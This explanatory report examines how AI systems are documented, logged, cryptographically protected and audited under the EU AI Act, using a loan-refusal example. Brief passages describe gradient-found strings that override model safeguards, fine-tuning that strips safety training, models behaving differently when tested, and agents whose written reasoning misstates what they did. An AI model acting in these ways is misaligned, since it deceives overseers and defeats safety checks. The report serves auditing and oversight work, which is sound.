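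The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities enough information to assess this themselves. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission must create.

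The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the system's purpose and version, and how this version relates to earlier ones;
- the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, any trade-offs, and what the system is "designed to optimise for";
- datasheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data;
- test procedures and logs, with reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons";
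- expected accuracy, overall and for the particular groups on whom the provider means the system to be used;
- the risk management system, changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

This demanding list includes what a system optimises for, which would have covered the choice to predict cost in Obermeyer and colleagues' health care example. For the loan, an honestly completed Annex IV file would record the new data supplier, the gap in foreign references and the tests by group.

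The logging duty is much vaguer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For credit scoring, an examiner could argue that traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" must include the inputs and model version for each loan decision, but a lender could read the article more narrowly.

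The periods for keeping records also differ widely. *Article 18*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. The same rule covers quality management documents, the papers of any outside body that assessed the system, and the formal declaration that it complies with the law. For logs, activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives a minimum of six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, subject to other law, especially data protection law. Deployers must keep logs under their own control for the same minimum period, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*.

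In the loan example, the applicant complained after eight months. A lender that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would still have extensive documentation of version 4.2 but no record of the inputs for her decision. Banks and other financial institutions may be an exception, because they have to keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Any other organization would have to justify six months as an appropriate period for decisions that people might dispute after that.

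Annex IV and Article 18 also don't list the trained model itself among the things to keep. A provider could delete version 4.1 and keep its documentation for ten years, even though nobody could run the model any more. Test data may be missing too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This protects the people in the data, but a later examiner may have to rely on the signed test report because the test data no longer exist.

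Another gap appears when a lender buys its model instead of building it. The software firm is the provider and writes the Annex IV file, but the lender may set the cut-off and decide whether a loan officer looks at borderline cases. As a deployer, the lender must keep logs and, for credit scoring, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but it doesn't have to produce an Annex IV file. The choice that mattered most to this applicant might therefore not appear in either company's technical documentation.

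The Act does more to connect a provider with its suppliers. If the software firm builds its product on somebody else's model, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. This duty exempts free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of the duty punishable by fines.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file and give it to the authorities on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets the file's minimum contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The file must cover matters such as the model's tasks, architecture, training method, data and computing power. Developers must also give separate information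 about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the technical file and the duty to inform those companies, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them.

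| Duty | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Documentation for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Documentation for general-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |
| Technical files and logs for high-risk uses such as credit, hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical files and logs for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

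As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require a European lender to keep an Annex IV file or a log of its decisions, although other laws may require some of the same records. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose compliance date moved to December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, already have documentation duties for new models. Enforcement of the rules that already applied began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

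The Digital Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date from the Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender whose model is in use by 1 December 2027 can therefore keep using it without an Annex IV file unless its design changes significantly. To check for such a change, an authority would need a change history, which is one of the records the exempt provider does not have to keep.

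The EU gave missing standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has requested and officially published, are legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament counted one finished standard on quality management for high-risk AI, with the rest still under development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

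### How good the records are in practice

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 100 items of information each of 13 companies disclosed about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release, including how people use the models and with what effects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

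Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and covered some companies for the first time. The spread of scores is more informative than the fall, since IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its models are not at the frontier, so its example may not persuade a developer that sees its training data as its main advantage.

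Earlier evidence on ordinary model cards is also mixed. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Of these three, an examiner tracing a decision would most need the last two. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with sparse or missing cards, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads, so developers may have a commercial reason to document their work.

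Both studies measured what developers publish, but a company can keep excellent records without disclosing any of them. Many of the models on Hugging Face are also hobby projects that aren't used for decisions such as whether to refuse a loan. The studies therefore can't show whether an auditor with full access would find a usable trail.

Evidence from inside companies suggests that documentation is often poor or missing. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documenting data as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, partly because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. Many organisations also lack effective logging, and data bought from outside suppliers tends to come with poor information about errors and labelling. In the loan example, the examiner's best lead was a note in the datasheet about foreign references, which nobody at many companies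 would have written.

### Agents that act over many steps

The loan model makes one calculation per applicant, so one log entry can record the whole event. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, choosing each based on the previous one, and may use software tools, websites and other agents.

Suppose the lender starts using an AI agent that opens the applicant's documents, orders a credit report, works out her income and then calls the scoring model. Its only mistake is to treat a one-off deduction on her payslip as permanent, which puts her monthly income at €2,100 instead of €2,600. A log of the scoring model alone would show a correct calculation from the wrong income, and an examiner who reran the model with that income would get the same refusal.

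To find the error, the examiner needs the payslip as the agent received it, every request the agent sent to a tool and the reply it got, and the instructions, permissions and model version in force at the time. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for these records because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run may take different steps, and the websites and databases the agent consulted may have changed. The lender therefore has to save any information it couldn't recreate later, and do so when the agent first runs.

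At 40 steps per application and 1,000 applications a day, the lender would store 40,000 entries daily, or ten million over 250 working days, many of them containing payslips and private letters. With that much to store, the lender will be tempted to keep only summaries. The examiner would then see the deduction only if the person or software that wrote the summary had flagged it as important.

The log should include an agent's written reasoning, which often reveals more than the final answer. But that reasoning can misrepresent how the agent reached its decision, so an examiner should treat it as a lead and not as proof. The records kept by the tools are firmer evidence. If the agent wrote "I checked the employer's website" but the browser log contains no such visit, the examiner should rely on the browser log.

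Human approvals also become harder to interpret. If a clerk approves 300 agent actions a day, the log records her name and the time for each one. It cannot show whether she read any of them before approving them, although the time between clicks may give a hint.

Several companies may also hold parts of the same trail. The lender's agent might request a report from a credit bureau's agent, which might query a bank's agent. Each company keeps its own log, and nobody can join the logs unless they share an identifier for the task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Such an identifier would link records across a chain of agents, as the decision number does for the loan. The European Union mentions "Agentic AI" in its new classification of the systems that outside bodies may assess, but it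 left the article on logging unchanged, so the Act does not list what an agent's log must contain.

### Intentions, behaviour and right decisions

One objection to relying on documents is that they describe what people intended to build, while harm comes from what the system does. Datasheets, model cards and risk assessments are people's accounts of their own work. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, described auditing in 1996 as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, a company under audit may gradually favour practices that are easy to document, whether or not they improve its system.

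The objection is right about documents read on their own. It is weaker against a trail, which also contains logs and raw test results, and much of a trail's value comes from comparing stated intentions with evidence of behaviour. Suppose the model card for version 4.2 warns against scoring people with no domestic credit history, and the logs show that the lender scored 900 of them. Neither record would reveal the breach on its own, but an examiner who compared them would find it. The breach would be hard to establish if the developer had never written down its intentions.

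The documentation trail covers only behaviour that somebody chose to log or test. NIST's early facial recognition tests did not measure demographic differences, so better records of those tests would not have revealed these differences. Finding them required a new test, and an outsider needs access to the system as well as its records to run one.

The other half of the objection, that a complete file doesn't make a decision right, is true of the loan. The head of credit risk considered a human review of borderline cases, rejected it to save money, and signed her name. The trail is complete, but the applicant may still have a fair grievance. The record lets a regulator or court challenge the reason the lender gave at the time, instead of one it thought of after the complaint. Someone still has to decide whether saving money was a good enough reason.

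Under the AI Act, the technical file must show that a system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and data quality, so an honest description of a bad system would not be enough. But most of the standards that should make those requirements measurable are unfinished. Until they exist, two lenders could submit equally complete files, one reporting that its model wrongly refuses recent immigrants twice as often as other applicants and the other reporting no difference. An examiner would have no agreed threshold for failing the first.

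## How records are protected against later alteration

The lender in the example keeps the records that an examiner would use against it. After the complaint arrives, an employee could change the logged estimate from 53 to 63 per cent so that the case no longer looks borderline, add a test on recent immigrants to an old test report, or delete the proposal for a loan officer's review. Passwords and access rules offer little protection, because the lender's staff administer them.

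Cryptography can make later changes to records detectable. The simplest method takes almost no computing power. The most ambitious methods can show that a company is running the same model an auditor tested, but they still require a lot of computing power for large language models.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An outsider who holds only the hash of a test report can therefore check later whether the lender has handed over the original.

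A log grows with every decision, so each new hash should also cover everything before it. A hash chain does this by feeding the previous hash into the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th log entry, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. The table shows three entries with invented four-character hashes, though real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash if entry 1 reads 63% |
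|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, version 4.2, 53%, refused | 7c1e | e358 |
| 2 | 10:05, version 4.2, 31%, approved | b90a | 1d6b |
| 3 | 10:09, version 4.2, 72%, refused | 42f7 | 90c4 |

If the lender changes 53 to 63 and leaves the hashes alone, entry 1 no longer matches 7c1e. If it replaces 7c1e with e358, entry 2 no longer matches b90a, because b90a depended on the old hash. The lender can recompute all the hashes, but the chain then ends in 90c4 instead of 42f7, and an outsider who wrote down 42f7 at the end of the day will notice.

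Without that outsider, the chain proves very little, because the lender can recompute every hash in moments and present a consistent forgery. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software for AI agents that has a working chain of this kind. The software also stores the chain's length and last hash in a separate file, because cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. The paper acknowledges that this file can't serve as a remote witness because it sits on the same machine, where anyone in control could rewrite both the chain and the file.

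### Depositing records with someone else

The lender could get an outside witness simply by emailing the last hash to its regulator every evening, printing it in a newspaper, or paying a timestamping service to sign it with the date. In the EU, a timestamp from a provider qualified under the eIDAS rules on electronic trust services carries a legal presumption of integrity, as *Mandato* (2026) notes in a proposal for signed limits on what AI agents may do. The lender could also print the hash of an applicant's log entry on her refusal notice, so that she holds part of the evidence.

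The lender can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last deposit, so it has a few hours to make changes if it deposits every evening and most of the year if it deposits annually.

A hash also can't bring back a lost file. If the lender deletes version 4.1 of its model, the deposited hash shows only that some file once existed. To prevent this, the lender can deposit the files themselves with a notary, an archive or the regulator, perhaps in encrypted form. This would also preserve old model versions, which the AI Act's retention rules don't cover. But the depositary then has to keep valuable secrets safe, and the lender may reasonably worry about leaks.

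For many lenders, a deposited copy of the model and daily hashes of the records are probably enough. An examiner can pick 100 logged decisions at random, run their inputs through the copy, and compare the results with the log. If a different model had produced 5 per cent of the logged estimates, and its estimates differed from the copy's, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. More elaborate cryptography is useful mainly when the examiner is not allowed to see the model, or when the model is too large or too random to rerun.

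### Committing to a rule in advance

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in 2017 that organisations use a cryptographic commitment to fix their decision rules before they know whom the rules will affect. A lender, for example, computes a short string from a secret random key and the file containing its model and approval cut-off, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. If a court demands the rule, the lender hands over the file and the key, and the court checks that they match the string.

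Publishing the commitment in January would have prevented one kind of abuse in the loan example. The lender couldn't have written a rule in March to exclude a particular applicant and then claimed that the rule already existed in January.

A company might still refuse to open the envelope, or might have sealed nonsense in it. Everyone would then know that the company had broken its promise, but not what it was hiding. A court can draw its own conclusion about that, and in American federal civil cases, for example, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that deliberately let them disappear.

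Kroll and colleagues also wanted the public to be able to check individual decisions without seeing the sealed records. For each decision, the lender commits to the rule, the applicant's data, and the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome, and reveals nothing else. If every decision carries the same commitment to the rule, anyone can see that the lender applied the same rule to all applicants, even though the rule stays secret.

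A lender whose AI agent generates text partly at random could run it ten times and keep the answer it likes best. Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random choices from one recorded number, the seed, and having someone outside the organisation supply part of it. This makes the run repeatable and prevents the lender from trying different seeds until it gets the answer it wants.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

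An audit is no use to a loan applicant if the lender runs a different model from the one it tested. This can happen without bad intent, as when American election officials replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates because they wanted new functions or bug fixes.

Commitments let an audit start from a fixed model. In the scheme that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as a difference in performance between two groups. The developer then commits to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced it without revealing them to the auditor. A good score on the auditor's questions may still not carry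 over to other cases. *FairZK* (2025) points out this weakness in proofs of fairness based on a particular dataset.

After the audit, the developer can attach a proof to each live answer showing that it came from the same committed weights, but these proofs take a lot of computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 44 minutes to generate a proof for a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights.

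Newer systems are far faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, generated a proof for a whole 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. A lender that needed one such proof for each of 1,000 applications a day would pay about $64 a day, or $2,560 if an agent took 40 steps of that length per application.

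Sable can produce exact proofs only for a version of a model that uses whole numbers throughout, because ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests run together. The company has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and for Qwen2.5-32B that version predicts text somewhat less well than the original. The proofs also leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models but not models whose weights a developer keeps secret.

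Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. *Maverick* (2026), a paper with the same name as the model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. In the paper's own method, the customer's computer does the checking while the answer arrives, so the server does no extra work. For the same model, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of the roughly 400 gigabytes of weights.

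*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported times for many such systems and warns against comparing them directly, because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. The same caution applies to this table.

| System | Model size (weights) | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
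| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens, main operations only | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 58.8 s for one token after 1,024 | *Maverick* |

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. For now, developers have to rely on ordinary records to support a claim that a large model was trained only on the data in its datasheet.

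A faster approach checks only samples of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate value in a model's calculation. The checker picks one output value at random and recomputes it from the values that fed into it, then does the same for one of those, and so on back to the input. This cuts the company's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The check reliably caught models that behaved very differently from the promised one, and the researchers' attempted forgeries also failed. But the guarantee is statistical, and a small change to the model might go undetected. The values revealed during checking also disclose some information about the model.

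### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. A remote checker sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so the company can't reuse an old report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this procedure, known as remote attestation.

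In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit that runs in a sealed area of a chip. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither sees what the other loaded. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When the model later answers a customer, another signed statement shows that the same model produced the answer.

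The researchers' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on CPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on a GPU without these protections. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in sealed areas to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

Attested hardware is therefore the more practical choice for large models that must stay secret, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have broken into sealed areas in several ways, including measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since one compromised chip is enough to expose the model.

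An auditor of a frontier developer needs to establish more than the identity of one model. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The proof systems that appeared later that year remove part of the technical obstacle, but they don't show which other models a company uses internally or what its managers knew.

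### False and missing records

All these tools protect a record only from the moment somebody seals it. If a clerk types nine months instead of nineteen for the applicant's time in her job, the chain will preserve the error. A zero-knowledge proof will confirm that version 4.2 gives 53 per cent for nine months, but it won't reveal that the clerk entered the wrong number.

A chain also cannot reveal that an entry was never recorded. A lender could send some applications through a second copy of the model with logging switched off. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research on logs has concentrated on making them unalterable, and instead examines whether they stay complete under a heavy load. An overloaded system may drop entries by accident.

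Checking that a log is complete requires evidence from outside it. An examiner can compare the number of entries with the number of refusal notices sent, or with the credit bureau's count of reports the lender ordered. If the bureau supplied 1,000 reports and the log has 940 entries, the lender has to account for the other 60. Entries are also harder to invent if the software writes each one when the event happens, and stores it safely before releasing the decision, than if it writes up the whole case at the end.

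A company that keeps a true and complete log still has to meet its other duties. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident receipts for AI decisions, points out that logging can support the human oversight the AI Act requires but can't replace it.

### Long retention and the right to deletion

A log that is useful to an examiner also holds detailed records of thousands of people's incomes, debts and jobs. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. The law makes exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims, but a lender can't know in advance which applicants will complain. If it deletes logs after six months, an applicant who complains after eight has no evidence, but if it keeps them for ten years, a single break-in could expose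 everyone who applied in that time.

In a simple hash chain, nobody can recheck the link for a deleted entry. The usual solution is to chain commitments instead of the entries themselves, with each commitment computed from an entry and a random key. When an entry is due for deletion, the lender deletes it and its key but leaves the commitment in place. The chain still passes the check, and an examiner can see that an entry existed and its position in the chain. Without the random key, someone who knew everything in an applicant's entry except a whole-number percentage could find it by trying all 101 values from 0 to 100 and seeing which one gave the right hash.

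*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for governments in which officials cannot back-date records but can delete them, and outsiders can hold them accountable for the deletions. Deleting a record this way may not satisfy the law, because what remains could still count as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

The lender also has to choose how long to keep the data, since cryptography can't determine this. A sensible period would last at least as long as people have to complain. The lender should set it before any complaint arrives and suspend deletion for disputed cases. Otherwise, it could use privacy as an excuse to destroy damaging evidence. The depositary could hold the only keys to the encrypted logs and destroy the keys on the agreed date, so that the lender wouldn't control the deletion.

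A proof made at the time of the decision can still be checked after the data behind it is gone. Years after the lender deleted the applicant's file, an examiner could confirm that version 4.2 of the model had produced her refusal from the inputs the lender committed to. But nobody could still check whether she had really been in her job for nine months.

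## What auditors may see and how they test a system

Cryptographic records can show that version 4.2 of the lender's model refused the applicant, but not whether version 4.2 treats recent immigrants fairly. An auditor has to test the model to find that out, and the choice of tests depends on what the lender lets the auditor see. One lender might offer only a web form for entering trial applications. Another might hand over the model, its training data and its test reports, and let the auditor interview staff. Both could truthfully say that an independent auditor had examined their system, even though the second lender's auditor could check more.

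### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main degrees of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, such as the probability a language model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights and can follow every step of its calculations or fine-tune it, which means training it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including code, training data, documentation, the company's own test results and help from its staff.

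| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Run test cases, compare paired applications, try attacks written by hand | Faults nobody thought to test for, and the cause of any fault |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Guide attacks by the model's probabilities, study some internal values | Anything in the parts the company withholds |
| Full weights (white-box) | Search for failures automatically, study internal representations, fine-tune | What data the company used, and what its managers knew |
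| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Review data, methods, decisions and earlier tests | How the model really behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors should at least be able to query a system, because this gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Queries work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. A model card may describe the loan model wrongly, but an auditor who submits an application to the live model can see whether it is actually refused.

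Queries can reveal a fault but can't show that a system has none. If the loan model used only 20 yes-or-no questions, an auditor could try all of the roughly one million possible applications. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter.

With queries alone, an auditor also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief would run the model without the filter.

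White-box access helps most with finding rare failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to a prompt pushes the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, make that change, and repeat. These searches often produce gibberish strings that override the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues think a person typing in prompts would be highly unlikely to find such strings. Auditors without the weights get some of this benefit, because attacks developed on open models have also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

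An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out what it could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability may remain, and researchers have undone safety training almost entirely by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples.

The case for studying a model's internal representations is less settled. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while one with access to the internals can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can hardly be adjusting its answers to them. But the model may represent them in a form the auditor's tools can't detect. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, three such tools helped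 an investigating agent no more than the transcript did.

Auditors can use documents to decide where to look. In the loan example, the datasheet's note on foreign references helped the examiner more than thousands of random queries would have. The company's own test results also help, because an auditor who knows what the company tested can test something else. Researchers who examined training data directly have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets whose creators had overlooked it.

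While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is a reasonable warning against relying on source code alone, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the code from an auditor who can also run the model. If a model has several hundred variables, an auditor can learn little from the code alone about whom it refuses.

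### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the lender approves recent immigrants less often than other applicants. Some difference will appear in any sample by chance, so the auditor needs enough cases to distinguish a real gap from chance. By convention, the test uses 5 per cent significance, meaning it wrongly reports a gap in 5 per cent of audits where none exists, and the sample is large enough for 80 per cent power, meaning the test detects a real gap of a given size in 80 per cent of audits.

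For two groups of equal size with true approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. Their sum squared is 7.84. If the lender approves 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, then

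n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 384

If the rates are 50 and 48 per cent, then

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The auditor needs about 25 times as many cases because the gap is a fifth of the size and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Campaigners could perhaps collect 384 cases per group by asking borrowers to share their results, but they could hardly collect 9,800. Volunteers would also be a skewed sample, since people with a grievance are more likely to come forward. If campaigners submitted invented applications instead, the applicants would have no credit history and would probably fail the lender's identity checks. But the lender already has a record of every application and decision.

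Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and one in twenty comes from a recent immigrant. Collecting 9,800 applications from recent immigrants would take 196 working days. With the full records, the auditor can compare recent immigrants with all the other applicants instead of with an equally large sample. The test then needs roughly 5,200 applications from recent immigrants, which take about five months to collect. If the lender deletes its logs after six months, the auditor has just enough data for the test, but only if it requests the logs before the oldest ones it needs are deleted.

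A two-point gap at this lender would mean about 250 extra refusals a year among 12,500 recent immigrants. An auditor with only 384 cases per group would detect a gap of this size about 9 per cent of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would give almost no reassurance that there isn't one.

The auditor also needs the records to compare applicants with similar finances, and ideally to check who later repaid, because a gap in approval rates may reflect differences in income or debt. The problem arises because the data supplier leaves out foreign references, and the loan model has no field for immigration status, so paired queries that change one field at a time could easily miss it. To find it, the auditor needs real files and some way to tell which applicants are recent immigrants, information the lender may never have recorded.

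Testing a frontier model for rare and dangerous behaviour is harder still. If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous act, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 dangerous acts. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but some models behave differently when tested.

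### Four levels of assurance

When auditors cannot settle a question by counting, they have to rely partly on what the company says. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The last column of the table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
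|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | The company's own statements, largely at face value | Already, with early pilots |
| 2: moderate | Partial internals, decision records and staff interviews, for months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
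| 3: high | Full weights, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks of hardware and software, with unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

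At Level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would not know whether the company has a stronger model that it uses only internally. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model under audit is the one in use, and asks staff whether they follow the written rules. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a whole training run would probably still succeed.

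A Level 3 auditor would try to catch that company by adding up the computing power it owns and comparing the total with the training and use it has declared. A large unexplained remainder could point to a hidden model. A Level 4 auditor would assume that the company is a skilled and well-funded cheat. The paper's example is a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

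The upper two levels depend on tools that don't yet work well enough. Level 3 requires compute accounting, which is technically hard, and cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models, which still takes far too long to generate for a large model. At Level 4, auditors would have to detect tampering inside the chips, partly by taking samples apart. The organisational obstacles may be just as serious. A company would have to let outsiders examine any system or decision for years, and someone other than the company would have to pay several accredited auditors.

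For now, the paper recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. However, a real audit may not fit neatly into a single level. An auditor might have excellent access to internal documents but run no tests, or see nearly everything for only two months. Readers would then learn more from a description of the auditor's access than from the level number.

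### Conclusions that expire

If the auditor had cleared version 4.1 of the loan model, the lender could still have been advertising that result three weeks after switching to version 4.2, when the new version refused the applicant. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit conclusions lapse when the system changes in a way that matters. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. If one of them changed, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had re-examined the system.

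The paper proposes more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how managers make safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each new release, major training run or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what can change overnight, including settings and the live system's behaviour.

An incident at Anthropic illustrates the case for continuous checks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap in their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and an annual review just before it opened would have found nothing wrong.

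It is hard to decide which changes matter. A new cut-off or data supplier clearly does, and a corrected spelling mistake in the refusal notice doesn't, but there is no agreed threshold for the many cases in between. For the loan model, the auditor could set a threshold that the lender checks after each change by rerunning 10,000 past applications. The lender would call the auditor back if more than, say, 1 per cent of the decisions changed. A general-purpose model has no such obvious test, because its behaviour may change in one area and stay the same in many others.

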